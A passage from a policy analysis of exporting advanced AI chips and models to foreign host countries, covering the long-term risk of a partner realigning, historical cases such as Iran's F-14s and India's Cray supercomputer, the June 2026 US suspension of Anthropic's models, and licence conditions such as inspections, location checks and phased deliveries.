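Demanding that a host cut its ties can also backfire. The host may turn to a Chinese supplier instead, a risk Dent and Rumley saw in the Gulf, and end up with stronger ties than the ones Washington objected to. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, says the Gulf states are "always going to be hedging their bets". If he is right, requiring them to cut ties with China first would amount to refusing them permanently.

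Ties still matter, but governments learn more by asking about narrower ones. A host's total trade with China is much less useful to know than whether a Chinese state company owns part of the data centre's operator, or whether a Chinese supplier can log into its network. The 2019 law on Turkey is a reasonable model. It doesn't require Turkey to stop buying Russian gas, and it covers other Russian weapons only if they would put the F-35 at greater risk.

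Even narrow tests are hard to apply consistently. Greece ordered F-35s in 2024 although it had kept Russian S-300s, an older air defence system, on Crete since the late 1990s. Washington may have had good technical reasons to worry less about the S-300s, but Turkey could fairly ask for an explanation.

### Evidence that officials can't publish

In 2019 American officials warned repeatedly that the S-400 could compromise the F-35, but, as Defense One noted, they gave little detail about how. A full explanation would have shown Russia what to look for, but without one, outside experts such as Stupples and Kofman had to argue from general principles. The same will happen when the evidence against an AI host comes from an intercepted call or an informer. The host can't answer an accusation it hasn't seen, and a company can't do much if it doesn't know which employee or supplier is under suspicion.

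Some of this evidence, including much of what newspapers have reported about G42, Huawei and Chinese forces in the UAE, reaches the public through anonymous briefings. Officials who brief reporters often want to stop or save a deal, and may describe only the parts of a report that help their case. In June 2020 American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian military intelligence had offered Afghan militants money to kill American soldiers. The following April the US government disclosed that its agencies had only low to moderate confidence in this. The earlier stories may have been true, but readers couldn't have known how uncertain the agencies were. Several newspapers can also repeat the same briefing, so a claim that appears in ten articles may have only one source.

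Officials with full access to the intelligence can still disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies examined aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were for ordinary rockets. The specialists were right, and their doubts appeared in the official assessment, but the policymakers who wanted a case for war relied on the CIA's view.

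A shipment of servers could cause a similar argument. Suppose an Emirati trading company sends 200 servers to a firm in Malaysia with a Chinese director. An export enforcement agent may see the start of a smuggling route, while a diplomat who knows the company sees a normal sale. Their jobs also give them different worries, since the agent will have to explain a missed diversion and the diplomat a damaged relationship. It would help if each wrote down what they expect to find if they are right, before anyone investigates further. Someone could then visit the Malaysian firm to check whether the servers are there and working.

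Officials need to know how closely intelligence agencies have watched each country. Agencies tend to watch countries they already suspect, so they will find more Chinese contacts in Abu Dhabi than in a capital they aren't watching. A difference in the number of reports on the two countries will therefore partly reflect earlier suspicions.

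## Predicting whether a partner will stay aligned

Officials assessing a host country can look up who owns a data centre, inspect its servers and find out which Chinese companies can log into its network. These checks cover the present, but the building and its power connection may last for decades, so the risk of an approval granted in 2026 also depends on who governs the country in 2040. None of the official criteria for judging partners requires a forecast that long, and such forecasts have a poor record.

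### Iran's F-14s

The United States wrongly bet that Iran would stay aligned with it. In May 1972 President Nixon visited Tehran and agreed to sell some of the most advanced American aircraft to the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who wanted to stop Soviet reconnaissance flights over his country. In 1974 the Shah ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, then the US Navy's newest fighter, along with the Phoenix missile, which could hit an aircraft more than 150 kilometres away. Iran received 79 of the aircraft between 1976 and 1978 and is the only foreign country ever to have received any.

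An official assessing Iran's reliability in 1974 would have found little reason to doubt it. The Shah had been on the throne since 1941 and had kept it in 1953 with the CIA's help. He let the United States run listening posts in northern Iran that tracked Soviet missile tests. On New Year's Eve 1977, President Carter called Iran "an island of stability" in a toast, and in August 1978 the CIA judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah fled in January 1979, and within weeks his American-made F-14s belonged to a government that regarded the United States as an enemy.

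American experts had expected Iran's dependence on them to limit what it could do with its F-14s. In 1976 a Senate committee's staff reported that Iran probably couldn't fight a war with its new weapons in the next five to ten years without daily American support. Four years later Iraq invaded, and Iranian crews flew F-14s throughout the eight-year war. They stripped some aircraft to repair others, made some parts locally and bought the rest from smugglers. The American embargo usually kept much of the fleet grounded, but it never stopped Iran from flying the F-14. In 2007 the Pentagon was still worried enough to stop selling surplus F-14 parts, and in June 2025 Israel bombed F-14s at a Tehran airport.

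Washington also had to worry about the aircraft's secret technology. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever examined an Iranian F-14 or Phoenix missile, but the US Navy had to plan as though it had.

### Reading alignment from UN votes

Political scientists usually measure a government's alignment by its votes in the UN General Assembly, where almost every country votes on dozens of resolutions a year. The simplest method is to count how often a country votes with the United States. But if the Assembly holds more votes on Israel one year, most countries will vote with it less often, even if none of them has changed its policy.

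Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, dealt with this problem by placing every country on a single line for each year from 1946 to 2012, according to its position on the US-led liberal order. For each resolution, their model estimates two cut-off points on the line. Countries beyond one cut-off tend to vote yes, those beyond the other no, and those in between abstain. The General Assembly votes repeatedly on some resolutions with nearly the same wording, so these can serve as fixed points of comparison between years. If a country starts voting differently on one of them, its position has probably changed. If it agrees with Washington less only because the agenda has changed, its estimated position should stay about the same.

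A score based on UN votes describes a government's general outlook well, but is a weak guide to what it would do with a data centre. A vote on decolonisation has almost no consequences for the government that casts it. The Gulf monarchies often vote against the United States while hosting its military bases. India has voted against the United States on most contested resolutions for decades, yet BIS keeps India on its most favoured list. The score also measures distance from the American position, which isn't the same as closeness to China.

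A country's alignment seldom changes much from one year to the next, so last year's alignment predicts this year's quite well. However, officials mainly need warning of the rare large shift, and votes provide little. Iran's diplomats, for example, voted as the Shah wanted until he fell, so their votes gave little warning of the change that followed.

### New leaders and fallen regimes

A change of leader is the most obvious thing to watch for. In 2015 Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll compared countries' UN votes before and after leaders changed. Votes shifted more when the new leader relied on different social groups than the old one had, and this effect was stronger in non-democracies. This matches research on alliances, which found that new leaders with new supporters caused most of the problems in autocracies.

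In their later book, Leeds and Mattes found the same pattern for economic sanctions but not for trade. When a leader with different supporters took office, democracies were as likely as other governments to change their trade policy. An AI data centre deal is partly a trade deal, so a democratic host that would never leave an alliance might still reopen the deal's terms after an election.

When an autocracy changes its leader, its votes also tend to drift towards a neutral position. Washington would welcome this from a hostile country, but an unusually close partner is more likely to move away from Washington than closer to it.

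A regime can outlast its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. When Islamists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, another officer from his inner circle replaced him and the regime continued. Iran's revolution, by contrast, ended the regime by putting a different group in charge. Across autocracies since the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

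Their data allow a rough estimate of how often autocratic regimes fall. They cover 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people, for a total of 4,587 years of rule. If all of them had ended by 2010, the rate would be 280 divided by 4,587, or about 6 percent a year. Many were still in power then, so the true rate is lower.

Even a more exact figure would be hard to apply to a Gulf monarchy, because it would average short-lived military juntas with the long-ruling families of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. But a long reign doesn't guarantee that a family will stay in power. The Pahlavi dynasty ruled Iran for 53 years before it fell, and the UAE has existed for 55.

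A country can also change sides without a change of regime. Egypt was the Soviet Union's most important Arab partner in 1970, when Sadat succeeded Gamal Abdel Nasser, a fellow officer from the same ruling group. Two years later Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers, and by the end of the decade Egypt was a US partner. Egypt then passed Soviet MiG-23 fighters to China and to the United States, whose pilots trained against them in Nevada. Soviet technology had leaked through a host country, and an analyst using data on regime collapse would not have predicted it.

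### The record of expert forecasts

Governments also ask people who know the country. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

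Later work was more encouraging about short-term forecasts. In a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's best volunteers were reliably better than chance. They started from how often similar events had happened before, made numerical estimates and revised them often. But most of the questions closed within a year, and an official who approves a data centre has to think much further ahead.

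In 2024 Tetlock and three colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for five, ten and twenty-five years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nuclear programmes take years and leave visible signs, whereas borders can move suddenly when a state breaks up. A partner's realignment can be slow or sudden. Malaysia or Indonesia might drift towards China in ways a specialist would notice, but a palace coup would give much less warning.

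In Iran, the experts also had trouble seeing what was happening. The Shah disliked American contact with his opponents, and Washington avoided such contact partly because it needed him. American diplomats therefore knew the court far better than the mosques and bazaars where his opponents organised the revolution. The same could happen in a country that hosts a lot of American computing, since an ambassador trying to protect a large investment won't be eager to meet the ruler's opponents.

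### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a small yearly chance of realignment becomes a large one over the life of a site. If *h* is the chance that a partner realigns in any given year, the chance that it stays aligned that year is 1 − *h*. To stay aligned for *T* years it has to do this *T* times, so the chance that it realigns at some point is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose a partner has a 3 percent chance of realigning each year, an invented figure. The chance that it stays aligned for five years is 0.97^5, or about 86 percent, which leaves a 14 percent chance of realignment. Over fifteen years, the chance of realignment is about 37 percent.

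| Yearly chance of realignment | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent |
| 3 percent | 14 percent | 37 percent | 60 percent |
| 6 percent | 27 percent | 60 percent | 84 percent |

Nobody can say with much confidence whether a host country's chance of falling out of alignment is 1 percent or 3 percent a year. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much about Saudi Arabia, and over fifteen years the chance would be 14 percent at the lower rate and 37 percent at the higher.

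A few years without trouble don't help much either. An official might think a host's yearly risk of changing sides is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, which averages 3 percent. Five years without trouble make the lower risk only slightly more likely, because even a host with the higher risk would get through five years 77 percent of the time. The official's estimate should fall from 3 percent to about 2.8 percent. A good record is useful evidence of how well a host enforces the rules, but much weaker evidence of whether it will change sides.

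The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it is probably higher around successions, wars and economic crises. An official who knows that a ruler is 80 and has no agreed heir should therefore use a higher figure for the next few years. A host could also realign without leaking. If half of the hosts that realigned went on to leak to China, a 37 percent risk of realignment would mean about an 18 percent risk of leakage, plus any risk of leakage before realignment.

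### What the new government would inherit

The harm from a partner's realignment would depend on which chips were in its data centres at the time. Data centre owners usually replace AI chips every three to six years, so a government that changed sides in the twelfth year would get recently delivered chips rather than the ones BIS approved in the first year. The United States could also refuse to send more.

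Older chips also become outdated quickly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a new chip is about six times as powerful as one bought five years earlier. CSIS also calculated that about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which came out in 2025, could match the computing power of 50,000 H100s. A host country that realigned with a rival would therefore have competitive hardware for a few years, then fall further and further behind unless it found another supplier.

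For chips, then, the five-year column of the table is more relevant than the fifteen-year one, provided that officials reconsider the host before each new generation arrives. But old equipment can remain useful. Iran's crews kept flying obsolete F-14s because they had nothing better, and a host that had lost its American supplier could likewise run old chips well past the age at which Microsoft would replace them.

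Model weights are different because refusing future deliveries does nothing about a copy that someone has already made. A model that leads the field today may be ordinary in a year or two, so stolen weights help a rival most in the first few months. But an outdated model can still be good at finding software flaws, and the rival can keep using it indefinitely.

With enough warning, the operator could delete the weights before a new government took control. Iran's revolution took about a year from the first large protests to the fall of the monarchy, which would have been plenty of time. But few people in Washington believed the Shah would fall until near the end, and a company that deletes its models and leaves the country too early loses a lot of money. An operator would find it easier to act if it had agreed beforehand on what would trigger deletion.

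### Hedging is not realignment

Many possible hosts do not intend to join either side. Instead they hedge, keeping good relations with two rival powers so as not to depend on either. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik compares hedging to buying insurance, because a government gives up some benefits of a closer partnership to protect itself in case that partnership fails. Vietnam, for example, upgraded its relations with the United States in September 2023, then received Xi Jinping in Hanoi that December and joined his "community with a shared future".

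Hedging between Washington and Beijing produces many of the ties that worry American officials, but a government that wants to keep both relationships has a good reason not to leak. If it passed American model weights to Beijing and Washington found out, it would lose one partner and become dependent on the other. A hedging government might even be more predictable than a devoted ally whose policy rests on one leader's friendship with Washington.

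The more realistic danger is that a hedging government will reassure Beijing with small favours. It may not check a Chinese customer's real identity carefully, or it may answer an American request for company records slowly, and it can deny having chosen to do either. Officials assessing such a host should worry more about smuggling and remote access than about a deliberate transfer of a frontier model.

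American restrictions can also push countries into hedging. CSIS expected the AI Diffusion Rule to make middle-tier countries "de-risk" from the United States, as Western governments had advocated doing with China. Some might build less advanced chips, cloud services and open models that they controlled themselves. CSIS thought the danger was a slow drift away from American control rather than a sudden change of sides. Because the tiers never took effect, nobody knows how many countries would have done this. Such a drift would be hard to detect with any of the measures above, because it would involve no change of leader and might hardly affect UN votes.

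### Who would depend on whom

Supporters of exports argue that selling a country American AI makes it more likely to stay aligned. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration hopes to turn America's lead "into an enduring global alliance". A host whose ministries, banks and universities run on American chips and models would lose a lot by changing sides. There is some evidence that trade affects alignment. In 2013 Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China also voted with it more often at the UN. The same should be true of American trade, though buying AI chips is only a small part of the ties between two countries.

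Others fear that the host gains the leverage. Brookings compares foreign AI data centres with Taiwan's chip factories, which made the rest of the world more efficient but also more dependent on one place. It acknowledges that AI sites are unlikely to become as concentrated. Still, if the largest training clusters ended up in a few foreign countries, the United States might have to promise to defend them.

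Both claims can be true of the same project at different times. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the government needs the company and offers good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't leave without losing much of its investment, so the government can raise its taxes or take the mine. A data centre has the same weakness, because the land, buildings and power supply stay where they are. But unlike a mine, an AI data centre needs new American chips every few years, which gives the exporter back some of its power with each generation.

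The balance of leverage depends on who would suffer more, and sooner, if the relationship ended. If a host runs 2 percent of an American developer's computing and gets nearly all of its own AI from that developer, the partnership mostly constrains the host. If it runs 20 percent and has a Chinese supplier ready, it has considerable leverage over Washington. A host can move from the first position to the second as its share grows, even if its views on China stay the same, so officials should recheck that share each time they approve an expansion.

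### The June 2026 order

The United States is an uncertain partner too. It has changed its policy on exports to the UAE several times, and it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. On 12 June 2026, its licence order to Anthropic cut off some of its closest allies.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. It did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could match the results, but it complied and disabled both models.

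The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order applied equally to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, despite their agreements to share intelligence with Washington. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit five days later, President Macron discussed with other leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" might regain access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

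The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, but it could happen again. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its new security commitments or if circumstances changed. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A host government couldn't have predicted the order from the regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and applied it to every foreigner. The department also treated a chatbot's answer as an export of the model, although the user never sees the weights or the code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Even if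 the courts reject this reading of the law, a hospital or bank that has built its systems on such a model can't wait for a ruling.

In June 2026, the administration that was promoting American AI abroad withdrew it from US allies and gave it back within nineteen days. This is hard to reconcile with research suggesting that democracies have steady foreign policies. In *Book Talk* (2023), an interview about her work with Leeds, Mattes argued that American foreign policy is more consistent than people generally assume. That may be true of alliances and sanctions, the policies that support the finding. But the research examines what happens when a new leader takes office, and the June 2026 reversals happened under a single administration.

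### Why a loyal partner might hedge

Threatening to cut off a country's chip supply discourages leakage only if the country expects to keep that supply when it behaves well. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that deterrence requires both a threat to punish someone for taking a step and a believable promise not to punish them if they don't. The June order hit Japan as hard as it hit countries with close ties to China. If Washington cuts off loyal and disloyal partners alike, even a loyal government has more reason to arrange a second supplier.

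The host can use the same formula as officials in Washington. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that the United States will cut it off for reasons unrelated to the host's conduct, the chance of at least one cut-off in fifteen years is about 54 percent. A prudent minister would take some precautions against that, even one who strongly preferred American technology and had no sympathy for Beijing.

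Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares it instead with 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American agencies collected data from internet companies. European customers started looking for alternatives, and much of their distrust outlasted the reforms that followed.

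The June order's effect on behaviour is less clear. Kerry notes that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control, but many of these must have begun before June. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries that give up on American AI will turn mainly to Chinese systems, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers. But Macron's first response was to ask for better access to the American models. China isn't an obviously safer supplier, since it proposed its own controls on AI exports in October.

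Some kinds of hedging should worry Washington much less than others. A ministry that keeps a downloaded Chinese model in reserve, running on American chips it already has, leaks nothing, and no supplier can switch the model off from abroad. Inviting a Chinese cloud company to build next to the American one is riskier, because it brings in engineers, network equipment and business relationships through which chips or know-how could leak. If US officials treat both as disloyalty, they may push the host country from keeping a backup model to inviting in the Chinese company.

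The June order also gives a host government a reason to take weights that has nothing to do with China. After seeing a model become unavailable overnight, it may want a copy it can run itself. It might order a local operator to keep one, or have its intelligence service steal one, and regard the copy as an emergency reserve. Chinese spies would then have another copy to try to steal.

The yearly chance that a host country realigns therefore depends partly on American policy. If erratic policy raised that chance from 3 percent to 4, the increase would be too small to notice in any single year, but over fifteen years it would raise the cumulative chance from 37 percent to 46.

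## Conditions attached to approval, and how breaches come to light

Nobody can forecast a host's politics fifteen years ahead with much confidence, but the exporting government can limit what the host receives and decide who watches over it. When it approves exports to a partner it doubts, it therefore usually requires safeguards, such as inspections, logs or a trusted company to run the site. In the 1980s the United States tried several of these on a single computer it sold to India.

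### The Cray in Delhi

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but American officials worried that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would get access to it. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, but India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, most observers thought the Americans had dropped both demands.

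India asked for the XMP-24, a two-processor machine made by the American company Cray Research. Washington refused and offered the single-processor XMP-14, which had previously gone only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. India accepted in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports a price of $20 million and a second agreement with guidelines for later computer exports.

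A month later an Indian minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the two models had identical processors and "exactly the same technology". The refusal limited how much anyone could compute in Delhi, but it would have done little to stop Soviet engineers from learning how the processor worked. A cap on the number of AI chips has the same limitation, because a host with 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips has far less computing power than one with 100,000 but has the same chip to examine.

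India dedicated the computer at its weather forecasting centre in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that it was under direct US security until 1994 and that Washington blocked its use for space and nuclear research. NDTV reports that Cray staff sat with the machine to check that nobody misused it. Either the concession reported in 1986 didn't last, or the Americans guarded the computer without running it.

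In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the report as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). The report is decent evidence that the safeguards stopped an open request from other Indians, but much weaker evidence about Soviet spies, who wouldn't have asked openly. The Soviet Union also collapsed less than three years after the computer went into service, so the danger that had held up the sale didn't last long.

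### The second machine

India's Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wrote to President Reagan in October 1987 that he hoped the Americans would upgrade the model quickly (National Security Archive, 1987). Cray built a second machine, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. But American officials spent two years arguing about safeguards, by then mainly because they feared that India would use the machine to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992.

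By then Indian engineers had linked up to 256 small, readily available computers into a supercomputer of their own, the Param. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. Two Russian research institutes were among its 14 buyers, and India could use it for nuclear research without American monitoring. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who campaigned against such sales, still thought the refusal was right. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. He had a point, since refusing at least made India do the work itself, but Washington also lost any say over how India used the replacement. A host country that was refused advanced AI chips today would find them harder to replace, because China can't yet supply comparable ones in large numbers.

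Milhollin had made a different objection in The Washington Post (1990), about a proposed sale of equipment to the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer. Embraer could legitimately calculate airflow around an aircraft's nose, but designing a missile requires basically the same calculations, so an inspector who read every log might find nothing wrong. AI has a similar problem, since an inspector can learn from a log that a customer trained a large model, but not what the customer will do with it. Milhollin also pointed out that a few years of inspections would cost more than the profit on the equipment, which was worth only $400,000. That objection is weaker for a data centre that costs billions.

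Those early supercomputers were relatively easy to track because manufacturers made few of them, and they were large and needed years of support from the seller (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). An AI data centre is also large, but it contains thousands of chips that someone can carry away separately.

### Matching conditions to routes

To find conditions that would make an unacceptable risk acceptable, an assessor can ask, for each leakage route, which condition would block it, who would notice a breach, and whether anyone could still limit the damage by then. A condition that nobody can check shouldn't lower the estimated risk much.

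| Condition | Route it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operation by a trusted company | Officials asking a state company for model weights | Recruitment of the company's staff; seizure of the site |
| Customer checks | Remote access by Chinese companies | Owners hidden behind other companies |
| Logs and inspections | Diversion; some unapproved use | The purpose of the computing |
| Bans on Chinese equipment and staff | Suppliers' maintenance access; some spying | Spies of other nationalities |
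| Chip location checks | Diversion | Remote access; theft of weights; know-how |
| Phased deliveries | A large loss early in the relationship | Chips already delivered |
| Expiry dates | Approvals that outlast the facts behind them | Chips already delivered |
| Power to cut off supply | Deliberate leaks by a host that needs more chips | Leaks that nobody discovers |

Most of these conditions and checks predate AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out standard terms for foreign buyers of supercomputers. Buyers had to monitor the machine round the clock, keep usage logs for two years and admit American inspectors at short notice. They also needed permission to let anyone run programs remotely or to make the computer more powerful.

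### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The best-known case of operation by a trusted company began in April 2024, when Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. The deal came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement discussed earlier, which despite its name is only between the two companies. Under the agreement, a joint committee reviews compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

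Chavez writes that, besides G42's promise to exclude Chinese customers, Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault", a separate area inside G42's data centre that would physically and electronically isolate the chips and model weights.

Because the text is unpublished, outsiders can't check how large the penalties are, what counts as a breach, or whether the committee has to tell Washington when it finds one. Microsoft also has mixed incentives, because it would be reporting a company it partly owns and sells cloud services to.

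The export licence gives Microsoft a stronger reason to be strict than the private agreement does. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a site Microsoft operates in the UAE. The conditions restricted access by staff from embargoed countries and from organisations on US restricted lists, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). If Microsoft breaks a condition, the US government can fine it or refuse its next application. The government has no comparable power under the private agreement, which it never signed.

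Like the agreement, the licence appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese shareholdings although the agreement did not require it to, so Microsoft may have no claim if G42 reverses those decisions. An assessor who wants such steps to last should make them licence conditions.

### Customers, staff and inspectors

Customer checks are the main defence against remote access. The January 2026 terms for selling chips to China rely on them and also require the licence holder to restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The checks work best when the operator would lose more from an American penalty than it earns from the customer. Each check covers only one operator, so nobody automatically sees how much computing a customer rents across all operators.

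Software can help by recognising what kind of work the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using signs such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests assumed cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when a customer tries to hide what it is doing.

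Bans on Chinese equipment remove the access a supplier might otherwise have through maintenance. Bans on Chinese staff are cruder, because they make it harder for Chinese intelligence to place its own people in the building but don't stop it from recruiting an Emirati, Indian or American engineer. Limiting what any one employee can copy would protect against insiders of any nationality.

Inspections can detect missing hardware without counting all of it. If a share *f* of the servers has gone and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

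1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the servers in a large data centre are missing, an inspector who checks 100 has a 63 percent chance of finding out, and one who checks 300 has a 95 percent chance. The inspector has to choose the servers, without letting the operator know in advance, and confirm that each one works.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how the servers are being used. Johnson (2000), testifying to senators for GAO in *Export Controls*, said that visits to exported supercomputers confirmed where the machines were but, as usually conducted, didn't verify their use. Sometimes inspectors couldn't enter at all. The Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer bound for a classified Israeli site that was closed to Americans. Reviewers first voted against the sale, and Cray explained that the machine "was going into a black hole". Washington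 then raised the speed threshold for requiring a security plan, and the sale went ahead without one.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check lets an official find out whether a chip has moved without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If *t* is the time in milliseconds between sending the message and receiving the reply, the chip is at most

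100 × *t* kilometres away.

If the server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That rules out China, whose nearest province is almost 2,000 kilometres away. The check only has to show that the chip is in a permitted region, not find the exact building.

Most replies take longer than the distance requires, because networks and computers add delays. In simulations for *5G CATS*, honest replies over an ordinary 5G connection took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. A checker who accepted all of them would allow for 30 milliseconds of variation, which corresponds to 3,000 kilometres. A faster type of 5G connection cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. But the proposed design needs a radio built into the same package as the chip, so it can't help with chips that countries already have.

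Nvidia offers software that reports a chip's status, but data centre operators choose whether to use it and can remove it. A draft of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft doesn't specify what enforcement would follow if a buyer falsified the signals.

Location checks are worth requiring where smuggling is the main concern, but they do nothing about a Chinese customer who rents the chips without moving them. Meters inside the chip could record how much computing it does. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips, so an official approving a site today can't count on them.

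### Deliveries, expiry dates and cutting off supply

Delivering chips in phases limits how many a host has if a breach is discovered early. Suppose a host will get 400,000 chips in four equal deliveries. If Washington discovers a breach after the first delivery, the host has 100,000 chips and Washington can withhold the other 300,000, but after the third it can withhold only 100,000. The threat to stop deliveries therefore weakens as the project nears completion, then recovers when the chips need replacing.

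A site can also grow between reviews. Chavez describes an operator that has 100,000 licensed chips and adds a few thousand more, then extra power, then another building. Each change looks small and complies with the rules, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials assessed. The old supercomputer terms dealt with this by requiring permission for any upgrade, and an AI licence could cap the whole site's computing power.

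Phasing also needs a believable promise that good behaviour will lead to the next delivery. By all public accounts, India kept to the terms for its first Cray, but the sale of a second collapsed because US officials couldn't agree among themselves on safeguards.

If an approval has an expiry date, officials can end a host's permission by not renewing it, without starting a diplomatic quarrel by revoking it. In 2025 the United States replaced open-ended permissions that let three Asian chipmakers bring American equipment into their Chinese factories with annual approvals. Expiry dates make regular reassessment more likely, but chips already delivered stay in the host country when the licence to ship them expires.

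Cutting off supply is the strongest sanction, but it would also hurt American companies with customers at the site. *Silicon Statecraft* proposes a milder version called a snapback. The contract would automatically reduce the host's computing allowance if a banned supplier or employee gained access, and restore it once someone had verified the fix. A host would probably take this more seriously than a threat to cut off supply entirely, because Washington could carry it out with less harm to American companies.

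Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that a Gulf host government that felt cheated could also freeze its payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

### The Data Center Validated End User scheme

The US has also tried approving data centre operators in advance, so that exporters don't need a licence for every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which took effect that October, expanded an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centres. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who qualifies.

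The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* require an operator to show that it can meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, follow US export law and respect human rights. The operator can rely on its record or on a "credible plan", so a new company can still qualify. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that applicants may have to give details of their customers, and that the host government must assure the US government that the technology will be safe. Unlike most export rules, the scheme therefore assesses both the company and the country.

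In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the scheme into a universal version, for companies from the closest partner countries, and a national version, which let a company build in one particular country. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* reports that companies seeking the national version had to be able to verify that their chips had not left that country, and that the rule listed location checks based on reply times as one way to do it.

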